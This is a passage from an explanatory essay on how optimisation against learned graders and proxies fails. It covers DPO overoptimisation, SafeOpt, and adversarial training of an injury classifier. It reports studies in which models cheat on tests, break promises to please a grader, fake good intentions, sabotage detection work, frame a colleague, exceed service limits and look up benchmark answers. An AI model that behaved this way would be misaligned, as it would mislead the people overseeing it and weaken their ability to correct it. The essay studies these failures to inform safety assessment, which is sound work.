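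In a follow-up essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner adds that an agent's values can be imprecise. A child who likes sweets can get plenty of them without judging every imaginable sweet correctly, because the child is planning to get sweets and isn't trying to fool their own judgement. An agent that wants diamonds and knows that its judgement is fallible even has a reason to avoid plans that might fool it, since being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds.

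### Planners that maximise a learned value function

Critics replied that many agents search for high scores whatever their intended goals. A typical planning agent uses a learned value function to score the outcomes its world model predicts, then follows the plan with the highest score. If the value function greatly overrates an outcome that the search can reach, the agent will probably choose it. The controller that made fireballs vanish in a learned simulator found that behaviour through a search of this general kind, without any intent to deceive.

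Turner's defenders answered that a capable agent would use planning as a tool, for example to find a route to the shop or a better way to make diamonds. It would have no reason to search for the plan that its value function scores highest, and it would reject some of the plans its planner produced as too strange.

The two sides tested their views on a hypothetical fake diamond that is much easier to make than a real one, but which the agent's value function counts as real. The critic expected the agent to notice that it could make far more of the fakes and to switch to making them. The agent would consider this a good idea, even though its designer would consider it an exploit. The critic compared the agent to a person who values saving lives and decides that the best way is to upload people's minds to computers. The person would not feel tricked, even though their concern for others evolved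 in a world without computers and the uploaded people would have no genes. If the agent doesn't regard the fakes as a mistake, its wish to avoid being fooled won't stop it from making them.

A defender pointed out that making fakes takes different steps from making diamonds. In training, the agent earned rewards for activities that led to real diamonds, so its plans will tend to involve activities such as studying geology or asking jewellers. It would accept a fake if someone handed it one, but would have no particular reason to work out how to make fakes.

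The critic thought this depended on the agent's planning habits being more reliable in new situations than its value function. Suppose a new kind of fake becomes possible only after training. The agent has had no chance to learn to avoid it, and a planner creative enough to invent useful machines could probably invent the fake too. Training might also make matters worse. If the value function overrates blue diamonds, and its scores train the part of the agent that chooses actions, the agent may learn to seek out blueness and might paint its diamonds if given blue paint.

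The critic and the defender also disagreed about whether training would remove the agent's habit of trying odd plans. In the critic's example, the agent finds an error in its value function every 100 training steps and benefits from it for 50 steps, until the designer's corrections take effect. The corrections make that trick worthless, but nothing directly discourages the agent from trying the next one. The defender expected the habit to fade anyway, because making diamonds brings steady reward while odd plans bring no lasting gain.

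### How much searching a capable agent does

Both sides accepted that some agents need a robust value function. One example was an agent that chooses each possible future with probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is the future's estimated value and T is a small number. A KL penalty gives the same exponential weighting, but here the reference distribution is uniform, so a single badly overrated future can receive nearly all the probability.

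Choosing among ordinary candidates is much safer. A defender imagined drawing 10,000 pictures from a model trained to generate faces and keeping the five that a face classifier scores highest. These would almost certainly be faces, whereas a search over individual pixels could find nonsense with a higher score. The critic agreed that this could work, as long as 10,000 pictures were too few to include one that fools the classifier.

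Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much searching a useful agent has to do. Turner reported usually considering at most three plans, and argued that searching through every possible plan wastes effort. But even small searches lead to mistakes if the agent makes enough of them. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 10,000 scored 10 too high, an agent that compares three plans per decision would meet an overrated plan about three times in 10,000 decisions, and would nearly always choose it. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad one mistake can be.

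Another commenter similarly argued that people have produced cults and destructive ideologies even though each person considers few plans. The commenter suggested that an AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might come up with as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that most cults and destructive ideologies involved somebody trying to win over the victims, which an agent would not do to itself.

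Critics also expected agents that search harder to outcompete agents that search less, so developers would build them and someone would have to make them safe. Turner did not claim to know how to get the benefits of search without the risks.

### Instilling values or hardening a grader

Another criticism was that the story of the two children assumes the mother has already made the second child care about hard work. To train an agent to care about diamonds, a designer has to judge correctly which behaviour to reward. If the agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and the designer rewards it by mistake, the agent may learn to value pictures. Its later plans would then score well by its own values and badly by the designer's, which is much the same problem as a faulty grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026)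 cites a similar case from a simple game, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

Turner's side answered that the grade-seeking design works only if the agent wants high grades and the grader is right about every plan the agent can think of. The other design requires only that the agent want diamonds. The designer's rewards then have to be accurate only for what the agent does in training, not for every plan a more intelligent version might later invent.

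The critic thought that both designs ultimately depend on judging an agent's plans accurately, but conceded that an evaluator 80% of the way to perfect might be enough to instil good values, while a grade-seeking agent might need one more than 99% of the way there. The critic also saw an advantage in grade-seeking agents. A designer who hasn't decided between diamonds and sapphires can have the grader favour plans that help them decide, whereas an agent that already values diamonds would have an incentive to keep that value even if the designer later preferred sapphires.

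This debate produced no experiments. If Turner is right, the grader has to be accurate only on the agent's behaviour during training, a much weaker requirement than accuracy on everything a search could find. But the agent's values must lead to good choices in situations that never arose in training. That is also a kind of robustness out of distribution, though without an optimiser searching for the failures.

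### Imitation

An agent trained only to imitate people predicts what a person would do next and does that, without trying to raise a score. One participant in the debate trusted such systems for this reason, and thought they needed protection mainly from users who deliberately feed them misleading inputs. Another pointed out that developers had trained the language model GPT-3 intensively to reduce its prediction errors, yet it showed no sign of trying to reduce them. For example, this participant said, it would not pick the most predictable text if asked to choose its own training data.

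Imitation limits an agent to roughly human ability, and the agent can be wrong about what people would do in unfamiliar situations. If developers then train it to score higher on a reward model, they are again optimising against a proxy.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues describe how it follows from ordinary training with a KL penalty:

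1. Under the penalty, the best policy π gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.
2. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward for every answer.
3. The usual formula says that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). The constant cancels, so this probability depends only on the policy and the reference.
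4. Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

Training can change the policy a lot, even though it does not generate new answers or look for ones that score highly. For the policy to imply that people prefer A to B 90% of the time, the ratio of A's probability to B's must be 9^(1/β) times the ratio under the reference policy. That is a factor of 9 if β is 1, but about 3.5 billion if β is 0.1.

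Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO overoptimises by training models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As they allowed the policy to move further from the reference, its win rate rose and then fell. With the loosest limits, the policy performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these curves well.

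The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. The largest showed little or no overoptimisation with one related method, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. Penalising length did not solve the problem. Among models of the same size, those whose implied rewards predicted people's choices better did not write better summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference. One person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The training loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy that splits all the probability between them has the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to C, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest equally between A and B. In a small simulated problem with a single comparison, all three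 methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the two compared sequences became less likely.

So a policy still needs to behave well outside its training data, even without a reward model or a search for high scores. The errors in this experiment came from how the policy generalised and did not require an agent that aimed for high grades. The experiment does not test Turner's claim about more capable agents that plan, and its judge was another learned model.

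### Whether trained agents seek out the grader

Turner's distinction between training an agent with a grader and the agent being motivated by one helps a designer only if training can produce agents that do not pursue grades. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code, though they still do so somewhat incoherently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a security test, and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

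Turner has argued that the cheating seen in 2025 does not show that agents aim for reward itself. Cheating might instead be a habit that training happened to reward. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to change what an agent believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

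| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents gave the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences because a model told only about the grader's might have followed it on the assumption that the developers shared it. To check the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

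They found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 tests, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users and leadership as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests also responded more to the grader, with its behaviour shifting by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

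These results are evidence against the hope that training with a grader will produce the second kind of child by default. They also fit Turner's warning about the first kind, since the late version of o3 broke promises when it believed that the grader wanted it to. But the experiment did not test whether o3 could find an input that fools a grader, which is much harder than following a preference it has read about. It also could not show whether o3 valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The tests covered only coding tasks, and models may behave differently on other tasks or after safety training.

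This evidence does not rule out training an agent with the intended values, but it does show how hard such an agent would be to recognise. When the grader rewards what the designer wants, an agent that cares about the task and an agent that cares about the grade behave identically, so the reward does not favour either. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and a developer who saw only those runs might have concluded that it was honest. Punishing the broken promises might not help, because a grade-seeking agent could just learn what the grader now rewards. Unless a developer has evidence from tests that separate the two motives, it is safer to assume that a capable agent trained against a grader may look for the grader's mistakes.

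## When one bad result is unacceptable

An agent that looks for its grader's mistakes may need to find only one that allows a disaster. Most of the guarantees described so far limit the average loss, so they do not rule out a single disastrous mistake.

Suppose a company has a million possible plans for running a chemical plant. Its proxy scores every plan correctly except one that would cause an explosion, which it scores 10 points too high. The average error is only 0.00001 points, and a test on 10,000 random plans has a 99% chance of missing the bad one. But if the extra 10 points put that plan at the top, a search through all million plans will choose it every time. A search through 1,000 random plans has only a 0.1% chance of choosing it, but over 1,000 such searches, the chance of choosing it at least once is 63%.

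To prevent the explosion, the proxy only has to score every disastrous plan that the search can reach, however unusual, below the level at which the company would accept a plan. It can rank the harmless plans badly and reject many good ones.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, separates the two kinds of problem in the essay *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if the system could seize resources or corrupt its own training before anyone retrained it.

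Let ρ be the most value that one decision can destroy, k the number of decisions before a retrained model takes over, and T the total number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is to lose at most a constant times ρk√T compared with a system that behaves as intended. Ignoring the constant, if ρ is 1 and k is 10, the limit is 0.1 per decision over 10,000 decisions and 0.01 over a million. But if one decision can destroy as much value as 100,000 good ones create, the limit for a million decisions is 1,000 times the total value at stake, so it guarantees nothing.

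When stakes are low, the proxy need not be accurate on unfamiliar inputs in advance, because each mistake does little harm before retraining corrects it. Christiano has a proof of this only for convex training losses and a perfect measure of value, though he expects neural networks to behave similarly. The commenter who argued that frequent labels make up for a fragile reward model was assuming low stakes.

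A system can still do harm when the stakes are low. Even if safeguards made every large change slow, AI systems could make the world worse through thousands of small steps that people did not understand and so would not correct.

### Testing without crossing a threshold

Sometimes even a test can do unacceptable harm. A doctor adjusting the electrical stimulation of a patient's spine cannot try a setting just to find out whether it is painful. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed an algorithm called SafeOpt for such problems. The user supplies a threshold h that every tested setting must meet, at least one setting known to be safe, and a limit L on how quickly the true value can change. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

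1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements, which gives each setting a low and a high estimate.
2. Take the low estimate of a setting already certified as safe, and subtract L times the distance to a new setting. If the result is at least h, certify the new setting too.
3. Among the certified settings, find those that could be the best and those whose measurement could lead to further certifications.
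4. Measure whichever of these is the most uncertain.

A variant also certifies a setting if its own low estimate is at least h.

In the earlier example, the true value is 4x − x², and its slope never exceeds 4 between x = 0 and x = 4. Suppose measurements are exact, the threshold is 2, and the search starts at x = 1, which is worth 3. With L = 4, every design within 1/4 of the start is certain to be safe. A search that keeps moving to the edge of the certified region next measures at x = 1.25, 1.61 and 2.07, just past the best design. It can never go beyond x = 3.41, where the curve falls to 2. But if the designer wrongly sets L to 0.5, the measurement at x = 1 certifies everything up to x = 3, and the measurement at x = 3 then certifies x = 4, which is worth 0.

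Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every tested setting meets the threshold and the search eventually gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. The search may miss a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region. The proof requires a correct L and a limit B on the function's norm, which roughly measures how sharply the function varies. B helps determine how wide the error bars must be.

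In tests on recorded film ratings and on the muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt rarely chose anything below the threshold, while an ordinary optimistic search soon did. However, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proof's error bars with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations. The correct error bars were often too wide for the search to make progress, and users rarely have a good way to find B. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function using two standard deviations, it tested an unsafe point in 2,862 runs.

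Fiedler and colleagues propose a version of SafeOpt whose safety depends on L but not on B. An engineer may know L from physics, because it limits how quickly a machine's response can change. Estimating L by experiment is circular, because those experiments would themselves have to be safe. So SafeOpt needs a correct assumption about how the true value behaves far from the data, but it does not need a model that is accurate there.

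### Redwood Research's injury filter

For text, a useful L is hard to find, since changing one word can make a harmless sentence harmful. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make a text classifier extremely reliable by training it on attacks. In their experiment at Redwood Research, a language model continued stories, and the classifier was trained to reject any sentence that might introduce an injury to a character. An injury that got past the classifier stood in for a catastrophe.

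Contractors first wrote sentences describing injuries that the classifier accepted, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. In a later round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

| | Before adversarial training | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test sentences | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
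| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The low miss rate came mainly from a strict threshold, which rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could propose another sentence. A strict filter would be more of a drawback in a task where good outputs are rare.

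The test was too small to show whether adversarial training had reduced the miss rate. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.3%. If n random tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Ziegler and colleagues had people label about 100,000 test sentences, each at least twice. The attack times also depended on the attacker, since the researchers found more serious injuries with the tool than the contractors did.

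Later defences have also mostly made attacks harder rather than impossible. Go programs still lost to new adversaries, and the hardened reward models that resisted a newly trained attacker had faced only one kind of attack. In CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company does not rely on its model to refuse harmful requests, because users can trick any model into breaking its rules. It also uses separate classifiers and investigators. If two checks each miss one harmful output in 1,000, both miss only one in a million, provided their errors are independent, which those of the reward model ensembles were not.

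### Whether exploitation is only wasted effort

The debate about labels left open whether an exploit does harm after people have corrected it. The commenter thought exploiting a reward model was harmless and only made training less productive. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour might strengthen a part of the system that works against its developers, and that later corrections might only teach that part to hide better.

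In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research published evidence that supports Gleave's concern. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic had used to develop its chatbot Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model's scores rose sharply on every test of misaligned behaviour when it learned to cheat, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in these other ways. In 50% of its answers to simple questions such as "What are your goals?", it pretended to have good intentions that its private reasoning contradicted. When the researchers gave it access to the code for their project, it tried in 12% of cases to sabotage work on detecting such behaviour.

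Ordinary training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked better:

- preventing the model from cheating in the first place
- making its safety training more varied
- telling it during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding a model to cheat increased its misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate its behaviour with breaking rules. Anthropic now gives this permission when training Claude, a technique called inoculation prompting.

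Attempts to reproduce the results with open models have given mixed evidence. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that cheating was easy to produce but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One model framed an innocent colleague in 71% of trials of one scenario but gave misaligned answers to only 4% of general questions. They also found that a KL penalty could lead a model to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. A penalty meant to make training safer may therefore make cheating harder to notice.

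In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models on more varied tasks without telling them how to cheat. Both learned to cheat, including on some new kinds of task, but showed essentially no wider misalignment. This remained true when the researchers told one of the models during training that cheating was evil. One possible explanation is that the models learned separate tricks rather than a general disposition. Another is that the documents used in the other experiments had taught models to associate cheating with malice.

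Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Inoculation prompting prevented most of the wider misalignment, as did removing the opportunities to cheat. They also tried training a model beforehand on about 56,000 documents describing cheating as acceptable. The model came to endorse this view, yet after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

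A remedy can also hide misbehaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for a format that resembled the code. After inoculation prompting, instructions worded like the inoculation prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. These experiments trained models on examples rather than rewards, and the effect was weaker when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

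### What carries over to learned graders

The graders in the cheating experiments were largely programs that ran tests, not learned models. A typical exploit was to end the program before the tests could run. A policy that writes long answers because a reward model overrates length may not associate this with cheating. If inoculation prompting works by changing how the model interprets an exploit, learning to write long answers may not lead to wider misbehaviour. Hiding an error from a learned judge is more like cheating on the tests and may be more dangerous. Yudelson and Ivanov cite an experiment that trained models on examples of assistants gaming their evaluations, many of them outside computing. Some, but not all, of the models then misbehaved more widely. None of this evidence directly tests training against a reward model.

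Other findings depend less on the type of grader. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that a model could learn to cheat when only 1% of its training examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other tasks. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's outputs could therefore pass on the older model's exploits by accident.

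Even a perfectly accurate measure of work can reward harmful behaviour if it leaves out a rule. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model on a set of tasks. Exceeding a limit on the use of an outside service produced more real work in only a quarter of these tasks. After 128 updates, 97.9% of the model's attempts at one task broke the limit and earned more than any permitted plan could.

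On 32 new tasks, subtracting a fixed penalty for any violation raised the share that Shen's model completed without one from 53.1% to 89.1%. In theory, the penalty must exceed the difference between the highest reward for a forbidden plan and the highest reward for a permitted one. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty must be more than 0.3. But using a penalty requires a check that detects violations reliably, and a learned check would be another proxy.

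Developers can also look for exploits before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) ran an attacking agent on its training tasks, closed the loopholes the agent found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. A stronger attacker might still find others.

### Questions for an assessor

Someone who has to approve an optimisation can ask for the following evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
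|---|---|
| How much damage can one output do before anyone corrects it? | An estimate of the worst loss per decision, with measured times for detecting a failure and retraining |
| Is the proxy right about what the search finds? | True values for a random sample of the search's final outputs, from a source that played no part in training the proxy |
| Could the search reach a rare disaster? | The number of candidates it considers, whether it follows gradients, and any enforced limit on how far it can go |
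| Have there been enough tests? | For a failure rate below p, about 3/p random tests of final outputs without a failure |
| How hard is it to cause a failure on purpose? | New attacks by people who did not build the defence, with the time and computation they used |
| Which assumption does the guarantee depend on? | Independent grounds for it, such as a physical limit on rates of change, and proof that the software uses the same error bars as the theorem |
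| Has anything changed since the tests? | Repeated tests with the current proxy, policy and search |
| Did training reward exploits? | A search of the training records for rewarded exploits, and behavioural tests that include cues from the training tasks |
| Would a second check catch what the first one misses? | The rate at which both fail on the same outputs, including outputs designed to fool both |
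| Could the system have gamed the safety tests? | A review of how it got its scores, and new results after closing any loopholes |

The last question matters because a test score is also a proxy. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2025 that evaluators had caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. Blocking the site that hosted many of the answers reduced the models' performance by about 15%.

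How much evidence an assessor needs depends mostly on whether a single output could do irreversible harm. If it could, a good average across the search's outputs is not enough. The assessor also needs a justified limit on how bad the worst output could be, or a separate safeguard that still works when the learned model is wrong.
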